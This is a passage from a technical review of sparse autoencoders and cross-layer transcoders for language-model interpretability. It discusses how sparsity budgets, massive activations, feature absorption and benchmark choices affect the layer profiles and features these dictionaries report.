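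The fixed count is another possible reason. The vectors grow longer with depth, and Lawson and colleagues rescale each one before it enters the SAE. Suppose a concept contributes 3 to a vector of length 10 at one layer and 3 to a vector of length 30 at a much later layer. After rescaling, its strength is 0.3 at the earlier layer and 0.1 at the later one, so it may drop out of the strongest 32 even though no block has removed it. Later blocks also normalise their input, so the concept is weaker for them too, but it may still affect the prediction.

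Some concepts are probably short-lived, but the experiment can't distinguish them from concepts that drift or fade. It may also have missed more of the persistent concepts in the larger models. With 32 active latents, the SAE missed about 10% of the variance in the Pythia models, but 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B.

The number of latents shared between layers is therefore a lower limit on how many concepts the layers share. Two SAEs at neighbouring layers may have no latents in common and still describe mostly the same concepts. So a change in the count from one layer to the next could reflect drift or fading as much as new concepts.

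### Where the profiles agree

The evidence is most consistent for the early layers. Sparse coding, intrinsic dimension and the models of Cetin and colleagues all give low values at or near the input, where there is also an independent reason to expect few concepts. Wild and Anderson's model fits this pattern less well, since its last two layers had fewer active neurons per token than its first.

These measures also all rise somewhere in the first half or the middle of the network. Because they rest on different assumptions, their agreement makes it likely that a typical middle layer does more, or holds more, than the first. It doesn't show where the maximum is, because the dimension peaks at different depths in models of similar size, and the depth of the neuron peak changes with the penalty.

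The measurements show no consistent trend in the last layers. BERT's weighted count falls there, several larger models have a second peak in dimension, and the neuron counts depend on the penalty and the amount of text counted. So these measurements don't clearly match the steep fall in active latents over Qwen's last layers under Cross-Layer TopK.

| Measure | Models | Profile found | What it does not show |
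|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized loss (Deng and colleagues) | Four small BERT models | Lowest at the embedding layer, higher in the middle, lower again at the end | The plain number of features, or differences well above 20 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the last token (Cheng and colleagues; Baroni and colleagues) | Eleven model tests, at 7–14 billion parameters | Peak at middle depth, with a second late peak in many models | How many features are active on a token |
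| Intrinsic dimension of all tokens (Mabrok) | Six models, 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters | Peak of 19–22 in the middle, lower at the end | Constant features, or features that vary together |
| Intrinsic dimension on multiple-choice prompts (Joshi and colleagues) | 28 open models | Clear hump in MLP outputs, more gradual change in the residual stream | Whether ordinary text gives the same profile |
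| Active neurons, with a sparsity penalty (Cetin and colleagues) | Model with 1.5 billion parameters | First two layers lowest, then a hump in the first half | Concepts, or the profile of a model trained without the penalty |
| Active neurons, without a penalty (Wild and Anderson) | Six-layer ReLU model | Per token, highest at layers 1–3; per batch, highest at the last layer | Concepts that stay in the stream while the block is inactive |
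| Layers at which each latent is active (Lawson and colleagues) | Mainly Pythia models | Often one layer per token, but different layers for different tokens | Which layers hold more, because the count is fixed |

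## Can a dictionary's layer profile be trusted?

The steep fall in active latents over Qwen's last layers may come from the CLT rather than Qwen. A CLT has to predict the output of every MLP block, but it doesn't have to compute that output the way the model does. If a different computation needs fewer active latents, training will favour it, and the count at each layer will then describe the CLT's computation rather than Qwen's.

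### A two-step computation in one step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show this with a tiny network that they built by hand. It has four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each either +1 or −1, and it checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. The first MLP layer has four neurons and the second has one:

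$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$
$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

One of *e* and *f* is 1 if the first pair differs, and one of *g* and *h* is 1 if the second pair differs. The sum is 2 only when both pairs differ, which makes *i* equal to 1. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

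Lange and colleagues then trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly with about two active latents per input, all of them at the first layer. Four of these latents each detect one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The CLT's layer profile is therefore about 2 and 0, even though the network can't produce the answer without the second layer's neuron. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network represented the second layer better, with second-layer latents that read only *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* and were active only when the answer was yes.

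The shortcut can be sparser than the true computation. A dictionary could have one latent for each of the 12 inputs that activate any neuron. One such latent, ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3), is active only for the input (1, −1, 1, −1), and it can write *e*, *g* and *i* together. If we ignore the rescaling that Lange and colleagues applied to the outputs, the average counts are as follows.

| Description of the network | First layer | Second layer | Sum |
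|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per neuron | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Lookup table with 12 latents | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Trained CLT | about 2 | 0 | about 2 |

The lookup table needs 12 latents and the faithful description needs five, but a sparsity penalty counts only active latents. The trained CLT did not learn the sparsest table, though it learned the same kind of shortcut. In a language model, a full lookup table would need an impossibly large number of latents, so a CLT could skip only some of the steps.

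### Why early latents are cheap

Once a CLT latent is active at an early layer, writing to later layers as well adds almost nothing to the sparsity penalty. Under TopK, the extra writes don't count toward the limit on active latents. In Cross-Layer TopK, they even help the latent get selected, because its score grows with everything it writes.

The tanh penalty of Ameisen and colleagues does penalise writing to several layers, but much less than it penalises using a separate latent for each layer. In the earlier example, one latent that wrote to nine layers had about a seventh of the penalty of nine separate latents. This difference also lets a CLT count a concept once when several layers strengthen it. The loss does not distinguish that case from one where the CLT skips a step in the computation. An experimenter can distinguish them by preventing the later layer from reading what the earlier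 one wrote. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce the same concept, but break if the later layer transforms an intermediate result.

### CLTs and per-layer transcoders in real models

Lange and colleagues trained JumpReLU CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 latents per layer and an average of 12–15 active. They trained the per-layer transcoders jointly on one summed loss so that these could also distribute their active latents unevenly across layers. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents at layer 0 as at later layers, and very few at the end. The per-layer transcoders had similar counts at every layer. This is the best evidence that a CLT's profile can come from its design, since both were trained on the same model and differed mainly in whether latents could write to later layers.

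They also compared public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, the share of the prediction that came from latents up to a given layer rose roughly linearly with depth. With a CLT, almost all of the prediction came from latents in layers 0 and 1. Different groups trained these dictionaries, so this comparison is less controlled.

One prompt was the text of the MIT software licence, where Gemma has to continue "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The transcoders had latents in late layers for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and steering against them made Gemma predict "selling". The CLT had no such latents, and its graph led mostly to latents for individual tokens in the first two layers, which suggests that Gemma had memorised the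 text. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the CLT could be right and the transcoders' intermediate step could be spurious. But the steering result shows that the transcoders' direction does affect Gemma's grammar.

This work offers a less favourable reading of Qwen's profile, which has 13.8 latents at layer 3 and 0.90 at layer 36. Zhuo and colleagues cite it to explain the large number of early latents, and treat the allocation as efficient. Lange and colleagues regard a surplus of early latents as the most direct sign that a CLT has moved later computation into earlier layers. Both readings rely on the same mechanism, and neither implies that the last layer does almost nothing when its count is near zero.

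The hump in the middle of Qwen's profile is harder to explain this way. Moving computation forward should produce a peak at the start, as in GPT-2, but Qwen's peak is at layer 16. Training per-layer transcoders on Qwen with one shared budget would be a useful test. If the fall at the end disappeared and the hump remained, the fall would come from cross-layer writing and the hump from something else.

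### Objections to the toy model

When the researchers discussed their work online, one reader argued that unfaithful circuits matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The 12-latent lookup table does fail on such an input. When *a* = 1, *b* = −1 and *c* = *d* = 0, the network still sets *e* to 1, but every latent in the table is inactive. The researchers agreed that testing unfamiliar inputs would be useful, but replied that two different algorithms can give the same output for every input, so faithfulness requires more than matching outputs.

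Another reader thought the licence example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. The researchers answered that the loss makes such misses likely and that they were working on more cases.

A third reader had tried a remedy that Lange and colleagues considered promising, which penalises a latent based on the sum of its output lengths at the different layers instead of their joint length. In CLTs for Qwen 3, it made little difference to how unevenly the active latents were spread. This may be because tanh levels off. In the nine-layer example, the single latent would have a penalty of $\lambda\tanh(9) \approx 1.0\lambda$, still far below the $6.9\lambda$ for nine separate latents. A penalty that kept growing with each output would remove the advantage of using a single latent, but it would also penalise strong activations. Lange and colleagues also suggest letting latents write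 only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest jumps but not the short ones.

### A single transcoder can be unfaithful too

Per-layer transcoders are not a perfectly safe baseline either. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, trains a transcoder to reproduce a layer that outputs the absolute value of each input. The layer uses two neurons per input, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The transcoder learns this same solution when trained on random sparse inputs.

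Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point *p*, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a latent of the form

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\alpha\, p \cdot x - \beta),$$

which recognises *p* and outputs all of it. The latents for the three separate inputs shifted so that they were no longer active on *p*. The faithful description of *p* has three active latents, while this one needs only one. The original layer has no special treatment of *p*, so the transcoder memorised something that the layer did not. How much it memorised depended on the product of how often *p* occurred and how strong the sparsity penalty was.

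This could distort a layer profile even without cross-layer writing. The vectors that a common phrase produces are probably closer to identical at early layers than at late ones, where more context has been mixed in. If so, memorising latents would lower the count most at early layers. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare Jacobians, the matrices that describe how each output changes with each input. In the true layer, each output depends on one input. With the memorising latent, raising any one of the three inputs raises all three outputs. Training can penalise the mismatch cheaply by using random vectors *v*:

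$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \big\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

This removed the memorising latent, but some other latents remained slightly off. Olah calls the results preliminary and expects that a real model's Jacobian should not be matched exactly, because superposition blurs it.

Residual-stream SAEs avoid this problem because they represent only what a vector contains, not how the model computed it. Their layer profiles still depend on the relative weight of each layer in the loss.

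### Equal size is not equal importance

Zhuo and colleagues rescale every layer's MLP outputs to the same average length, so a layer that hardly affects the prediction has as much weight in the loss as one the prediction depends on. The dictionary can therefore use many latents for an unimportant layer if that layer is hard to reconstruct.

The allocation formula for separate dictionaries shows how large the effect could be. If an error at layer $l$ has weight $w_l$, the best allocation becomes

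$$k_l \propto (w_l F_l)^{\frac{1}{1+a}} .$$

Suppose two layers are equally hard to reconstruct and split a budget of 20 latents, but an error at the second does only a quarter as much damage to the prediction. Equal weights give each layer 10. With the same model and concepts, weights proportional to the damage give the first layer 15.5 and the second 4.5, if the exponent *a* is 0.13, as it is for Qwen.

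For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues mainly measured quality by this damage, the rise in the model's loss when an SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. The damage was larger for the residual stream than for a single block's output, although FVU was about the same. If an MLP's output had 5% of the stream's variance, for example, missing a fifth of that output would amount to missing 1% of the stream, compared with 20% for missing a fifth of the stream itself.

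Even at a single site, a large difference in FVU can accompany a small difference in loss. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the instruction-tuned version's responses. The base-model SAEs had clearly worse FVU than SAEs trained on the tuned model, but they raised the loss only slightly more. This may be because tuning adds some features that matter little for predicting the next token.

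A layer profile based on FVU therefore shows where activations are hard to rebuild, not where errors matter. Loss is a better measure of where errors matter, but it can behave oddly. On users' prompts, splicing in a base-model SAE sometimes lowered the tuned model's loss, probably because tuning had not trained the model to predict what users write.

### Massive activations

FVU is also misleading when one direction contains most of the variance. Many language models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often the first. Early MLP blocks write them, and they draw attention to those tokens. As Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found, the first principal component (PC1), which is the direction with the most variance, can hold 70–99.9% of the variance in middle layers. If $w_1$ is its share, then

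$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} .$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the total variance explained depends mostly on $w_1$. An SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

PC1's share of the variance varies greatly with depth. In Pythia-160M, it is 10% after layer 0, 93% after layer 4 and 45% after layer 10. An SAE that reconstructed PC1 fully but missed 20% of the remaining variance at each layer would have FVUs of about 18%, 1.3% and 11%, so layer 4 would look by far the easiest to reconstruct. Using the same penalty per active latent at every layer would also distort the comparison. After activations are rescaled to a common size, layer 4 has less than a tenth as much variance outside PC1 as layer 0, so the same penalty allows fewer active latents there, however many concepts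 the layer holds.

Gemma Scope leaves out start tokens, which removes most of this effect, but some remains in the middle layers. Three of the SAEs with 131,072 latents that Delisle and Tan measured on Gemma 2 9B have similar L0s.

| Layer | L0 | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 49 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 21 | 58 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 35 | 51 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Layer 35 is the hardest to reconstruct by total FVU, but layer 21 is the hardest when PC1 is excluded, even though its SAE has the most active latents of the three. Qwen's profile is probably less affected, because Zhuo and colleagues discard tokens with extremely long vectors. A similar filter reduced PC1's share from over 99% to about 3% at layers 7 and 18 in the residual stream of the same Qwen model.

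Massive activations also use up the active latents that TopK allows per token. A TopK SAE can reconstruct one dominant direction in many ways, by combining latents that point partly along it and cancel one another in other directions. In SAEs allowed 64 active latents, about 63 of those active on tokens with massive activations were at least slightly aligned with PC1. An L0 of 64 on such a token is therefore almost useless for estimating how many concepts are present.

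Delisle and Tan's remedy is a bypass. They subtract the PC1 part of each centred vector *x*, train the SAE on what remains, and add the removed part back to the reconstruction:

$$x_{\text{SAE}} = x - (v_1^\top x)\,v_1 ,$$

where $v_1$ is PC1's direction. To see whether the latents are reproducible, they train SAEs from different random seeds and check how many latents have a close match in the other run (a cosine of at least 0.7). They look especially at the 50 latents whose removal does the most damage to the model's predictions. In Pythia-1.4B, with 64 active latents allowed at each layer, two seeds agreed as follows.

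| Layer | PC1's share of variance | Top 50 matched, standard | Top 50 matched, bypass | All latents matched, standard | All latents matched, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 14% | 68% | 30% | 23% |
| 12 | 93% | 8% | 92% | 63% | 62% |
| 23 (last) | 11% | 96% | 92% | 65% | 64% |

The SAEs have the same L0 at all three layers, but the latents it counts differ in how reproducible they are across seeds. At layers 3 and 12, which latents are most important depends largely on the seed unless the bypass removes PC1. At the last layer, the most important latents are reproducible even without the bypass.

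The bypass does not help the dictionary as a whole at layer 3, where fewer than a third of the latents have a match with or without it. One possible reason is that an L0 of 64 is too high for an early layer. On synthetic data, too high an L0 let many different dictionaries fit equally well. A sweep of L0 at layer 3 would test this explanation. If it is right, agreement between seeds should rise as L0 falls.

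### The same dictionaries on a random model

A profile could also come from the architecture or the text rather than from anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings. In a separate control, they gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the input carried no consistent information.

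To score the SAEs, a language model explained each latent from examples, then used the explanation to judge which marked tokens really activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control was close to chance. The scores distinguished trained from random versions better for the smaller models. Reconstruction measures were also mostly closer between trained and random models than between either and the control.

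The SAEs could still have been finding real structure, because a random layer can preserve the sparse structure of its input. If a vector is $x = Dz$, with a few nonzero strengths in $z$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but leaves $z$ unchanged. An SAE can therefore find interpretable latents at every depth of an untrained network, because the latents still track which tokens are in the text.

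One measure did distinguish trained models from random ones across layers. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as expected if later latents respond to more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low, so latents in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens.

The natural control for a layer profile is to train the same kind of dictionaries on a copy of the model with random weights and compare the two profiles. Heap and colleagues' SAEs can't provide this control because they have 32 active latents at every layer. The control needs a method that lets the count vary with depth, such as applying the same sparsity penalty at every layer or sharing a fixed total of active latents across layers. Each random weight matrix should have the same mean and variance as its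 trained counterpart, as in some of Heap and colleagues' copies, so that vectors grow with depth in a similar way. If the random model's profile had the same hump, the hump would be poor evidence of learned concepts.

The control would not rule out every artefact. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held only about 4–5% of the variance at every layer in untrained copies of Pythia-160M, so massive activations come from training. A difference between the trained and random profiles could therefore be due to massive activations rather than a difference in the number of concepts. Removing PC1 from the trained model's activations before the comparison would prevent this.

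## How the count changes the features that are found

Many people use a dictionary only to look up a latent, read the texts that activate it, and decide what concept it stands for. They never look at the layer profile, so L0 matters to them only because it changes the latents. At a low L0, a latent tends to be active only where its concept is present, but it misses many cases. A higher L0 reduces the misses but also makes the latent active where the concept is absent.

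### Three measures that disagree

In 2024, Gao and colleagues made an early comparison of TopK SAEs with various widths and L0s at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They measured reconstruction and three properties of the latents.

Probe loss tests whether the SAE has a latent for a concept that researchers expect to find. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising sentiment, they fitted a small classifier to every latent separately and kept the best result:

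$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)+(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\,\big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer (1 or 0), $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, and $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ before TopK. The measure therefore can't detect when a latent responds to the right concept but is often not among the $k$ strongest.

The second measure, Neuron to Graph (N2G), tests whether a simple token pattern explains a latent. It takes a text that activates the latent, finds the shortest ending that still activates it, and checks which tokens can be replaced without effect. This produces a set of short phrases with wildcards. A good explanation has high precision (the latent is active where the pattern matches) and high recall (the pattern matches where the latent is active). N2G can't describe abstract concepts, so a poor score may mean that a latent is either muddled or abstract.

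Ablation sparsity measures how widely a latent affects the model's output. Gao and colleagues removed one latent at a time and recorded the change in the score of every possible token at the current and following positions. For a list of changes $d$, the effective number of affected entries is

$$\left(\frac{\lVert d\rVert_1}{\lVert d\rVert_2}\right)^2 .$$

The effective number of entries changed is 1 for the changes (4, 0, 0, 0), 2 for (2, 2, 0, 0) and 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1). By this measure, removing a latent affected 10–14% of the entries, compared with 60% for removing one coordinate of the residual stream. The measure is based on the assumption that a real feature has few effects.

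As L0 rose, N2G explanations got worse, but probe loss improved and the latents' effects became sparser. At an L0 of 512, close to the 768 dimensions of the model's vectors, probe loss and ablation sparsity both worsened. At this L0, explanations became easy in the narrowest SAE, with 2,048 latents, because the average latent was active on a quarter of all tokens, and a pattern that matches almost everything can explain a latent that is almost always active.

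### A latent for S that misses "short"

L0 also affects how an SAE divides related concepts. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letters of words, which are easy to check. They trained a linear probe for each letter on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream and compared each probe with the latents of the Gemma Scope SAEs.

One SAE at layer 0 had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, where several latents divide one broader concept among them. It is often harmless, since each latent still has a clear meaning.

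Feature absorption is harder to notice. In a layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". It is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the probe detects the letter and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085 is active on "short" and its variants instead. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510, but it is about five times as strongly active, so it adds about as much "starts with S" to the reconstruction as latent 6510 normally would.

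Latent 1085, the latent for "short", had absorbed information about the word's first letter. Removing this latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name that letter. After Chanin and colleagues took the probe's direction out of the latent, removing it had no significant effect.

They reproduced this with four synthetic features at right angles. When the features were independent, the SAE learned all four correctly. They then allowed feature 1 to be active only when feature 0 was also active, just as the token "short" always starts with S. The latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 added both features' directions to the reconstruction.

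Sparsity training rewards this solution. Absorption reduces the number of active latents needed for the word "short" from two to one without changing the reconstruction error. If each active latent has a penalty of $\lambda$, this lowers the loss by $\lambda$ every time the word appears. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the benefit smaller but doesn't remove it. Because the reconstruction error stays the same, it can't be used to detect absorption. Hedging, by contrast, mixes features to lower the error when too few latents can be active.

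### Absorption at low and high L0

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words where the probe identified the letter correctly but every main latent for that letter was inactive. They counted a case as absorption if another latent pointed partly along the probe's direction and affected spelling much more than any other latent did. This method probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases where the main latent is only weakened or where several latents represent the letter together.

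Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested and concluded that adjusting L0 or width can't eliminate it. Absorption was more common in SAEs with a lower L0 and in wider SAEs. Splitting also increased as L0 fell. The main letter latents had high precision but low recall at low L0s, and the reverse at high L0s.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark with eight measures of SAE quality, extended the absorption measure to partial cases. On each word, they compared how much of the letter's direction comes from the main latents and how much from others:

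$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{contribution of absorbing latents}}{\text{contribution of absorbing latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}} .$$

If the main latent contributes 3 and an absorbing latent contributes 1, the score is 0.25. In the "short" example, where the main latent is inactive, the score is 1.

A study of more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds, with L0s from about 20 to 1,000, again found that absorption fell as L0 rose, but other measures were best at different L0s.

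| Measure | What it tests | L0 that did best |
|---|---|---|
| Automated ratings | Whether a language model can predict where a latent is active from a description | Often lower |
| Absorption | Whether the main latents represent a word's first letter | Higher |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan without changing its language | Above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one class's latents hurts only the probe for that class | Above 400 |
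| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents for a misleading cue, such as gender, repairs a biased classifier of professions | Moderate |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent can identify a labelled concept | Moderate |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50–150 as a compromise, but stress that no value is best for every task. An average over these measures would depend on which ones a researcher included, so the range is not an estimate of how many features the model has.

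Two of the measures, TPP and SCR, are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of the benchmark's evaluations on real and synthetic data. When 500 latents were removed, both TPP and SCR scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. When the usual 10 were removed, TPP scores had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the true features of a synthetic model. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. The higher TPP scores at an L0 above 400 are therefore weak evidence that such a high L0 is better. Chanin did not test the absorption measure.

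### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, the nested design described earlier, try to prevent absorption without raising L0. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the loss adds up the errors of nested dictionaries of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$. Leaving out the term against dead latents, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(m)} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

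where $\hat{x}^{(m)}$ uses only the first $m$ latents. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 128 latents and "short" comes later. If the S latent is inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary has nothing to represent the letter with, and its error rises. Absorption therefore now has a cost.

In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, especially at L0s between 40 and 200. Above 200, they often had no advantage. This fits the explanation, since absorption is worst at low L0s and a method that counters it can help more there. Of the five measures, absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing provide more trustworthy evidence than TPP and SCR.

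The nested design has drawbacks. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same L0. They were also the worst of the four kinds at recovering features in the synthetic benchmark described earlier. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. A Matryoshka SAE therefore reduces one problem of a low L0, but its latents can still depend on the L0 a researcher chose.

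### Why probing favours a higher L0

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline was on the front page. For each dataset, they chose the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs with a higher L0 gave better classifiers, while width made almost no difference.

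This doesn't necessarily mean the individual latents were better. A classifier with 16 or 128 latents can combine the pieces of a split concept, so splitting doesn't affect it much. A higher L0 also preserves more of the original vector's information. Classifiers trained on the original vectors did at least as well on average as those trained on latents, including when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. When Kantamneni and colleagues added SAE classifiers to a set of standard methods and used validation data to pick the best method for each dataset, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

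Chanin's synthetic tests suggest another reason. He scored SAEs on whether their latents had the right directions and whether they were active on the right inputs. The direction score stayed high at high L0s, but for most kinds of SAE the activity score peaked at a clear best L0 and then fell. Sparse probing results followed the direction score more closely. A probe can learn its own threshold for each latent and so ignore weak activations on the wrong inputs, but someone reading the latent's examples would still see them.

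This may help reconcile two estimates of the best L0 for Gemma 2 2B. Decoder similarity and sparse probing pointed to an L0 of about 200, but Chanin and colleagues' first-letter latents did best at L0s of 25–100. F1, the score used for those latents, combines precision and recall, so it penalises a latent for being active on the wrong words. The studies also used different SAEs and concepts, so this is only a partial explanation.

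### Selection rules at the same L0

If L0 changes the latents an SAE learns, the rule for choosing which ones are active might too. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate the interpretability of latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs. Gated SAEs decide which latents are active separately from how strong they are. The ratings differed little between the three kinds, and automated ratings gave a similar result.

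This suggests that none of the three rules produces obviously worse latents, but such ratings may miss the problems that matter here. In Karvonen and colleagues' automated ratings, the language model judges only 14 text samples per latent. A "starts with S" latent that misses "short" would usually get a good score, because most samples that contain "short" also contain other words that start with S. Karvonen and colleagues also note that automated ratings often fail to distinguish between different kinds of SAE.

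In their own reconstruction results, BatchTopK did best at L0s below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. Between 100 and 500, most of these differences nearly disappeared. The choice of rule therefore seems to matter most when few latents can be active, at least for reconstruction.

Small differences in feature quality are hard to detect with any of these benchmarks. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different design scored best with each seed. In a paper that compares two rules with one SAE each, one rule could easily look better only because of its random seed.

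### One SAE for many budgets

Comparing L0s usually requires training separate SAEs, whose latents don't match one another. Changing $k$ in a trained SAE avoids this, but Gao and colleagues found that a TopK SAE's error gets much worse when $k$ is well above its training value. Adding a second loss at $4k$, with an eighth of the weight, largely fixed this but made the SAE slightly worse at $k$.

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, extended the idea to every budget up to a maximum $K$. Their HierarchicalTopK minimises

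$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x-\hat{x}_j\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ uses the $j$ strongest latents on that token. If three latents at right angles have strengths 3, 2 and 1, the errors with one, two and three latents are 5, 1 and 0, and the loss is 2. The computer can add the latents one after another and record the error at each step, so training takes about as long as for TopK. A Matryoshka SAE nests latents by their fixed place in the dictionary, whereas HierarchicalTopK orders them by strength on each token.

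Balagansky and colleagues trained one such SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and a maximum $k$ of 128. It reconstructed activations as well as or better than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at $k$ = 32, 64 and 128. Its average automated rating was almost the same at 128 as at 32, while the ratings of the separate SAEs fell as $k$ rose. Reducing $k$ after training also left fewer of its latents almost unused than in the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

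Each latent has the same encoder and decoder directions at every $k$, so it can't turn into a latent for an unrelated concept, but the set of tokens that activate it changes. A "food" latent might be active only on "cheese" and "bread" at $k = 32$ but also on "fork" at $k = 128$. The stable average rating suggests that such changes do little harm overall, but the average could stay the same even if some latents got better and others got worse. To test this directly, one could describe each latent from its activations at $k = 32$ and check whether the description still fits at $k = 128$.

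Training on many budgets may also spread hedging. If the correct L0 at this layer is about 200, every budget in the loss is too low, and the loss weights them all equally. In the small synthetic model with budgets on both sides of the true L0, the SAE recovered the right features only when the higher budget had much more weight. Good ratings wouldn't rule out hedging, since a latent can contain a little of a second concept and its strongest examples can still be easy to describe.

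### Simple cues and varied concepts

Sparsity may also affect which kinds of concept get a latent at all. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, consider a vector with two parts, a fixed cue and a varied component:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g .$$

The direction $v_1$ might represent the word "wait", which often appears when a model reasons step by step. The component $g$ represents the many ways of expressing the reasoning itself, and is spread randomly over $n$ other directions with an average squared length of 1. With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ and directions at right angles, the best code sets strengths below $\lambda/2$ to zero and reduces the rest by $\lambda/2$.

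Suppose $a = b = 3$, $\lambda = 1$ and $n = 100$. The cue falls from 3 to 2.5. The varied part has the same total energy as the original cue on average, but its strength in a typical direction is about 0.3, below the cutoff of 0.5. The code keeps at most 12% of that energy, by a bound from Ma and colleagues, who also prove a similar result for TopK.

The researchers selected the 100 latents in each SAE that best separated reasoning from other text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated tokens into ordinary text activated 45–90% of these latents. The researchers tested 248 of the remaining latents with paraphrases and counterexamples, and none tracked reasoning reliably. The experiments did not vary L0, so they don't show whether a higher L0 would have found reasoning features. Reasoning may also be spread over many latents.

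Even when a concept has a clear latent, that latent can depend on how the concept is worded. In an SAE with an L0 of 114, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified English texts containing "living room" almost perfectly. Its score fell to 0.64 (0.5 is chance) on texts in other languages, and it was not active on the French phrase.

### Comparing features between layers

Suppose a researcher uses SAEs with an L0 of 30 throughout a model, and the "starts with S" latent activates on 90% of the words that start with S at layer 5 but only 60% at layer 20. The drop could come from the SAEs, because the first letter might be just as easy to read from the original vectors at layer 20, with more of it absorbed into latents for particular words. So the drop alone doesn't show that the model discards spelling as it goes.

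Only some of the studies can show whether this happens, because most varied L0 at a single layer.

| Study | Layers | Evidence about L0 and depth |
|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | All 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, up to layer 17 for absorption | Measured first-letter latents at several L0s in early and late layers |
| Karvonen and colleagues, on Gemma Scope | Three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Measured quality at several L0s and found large differences between layers |
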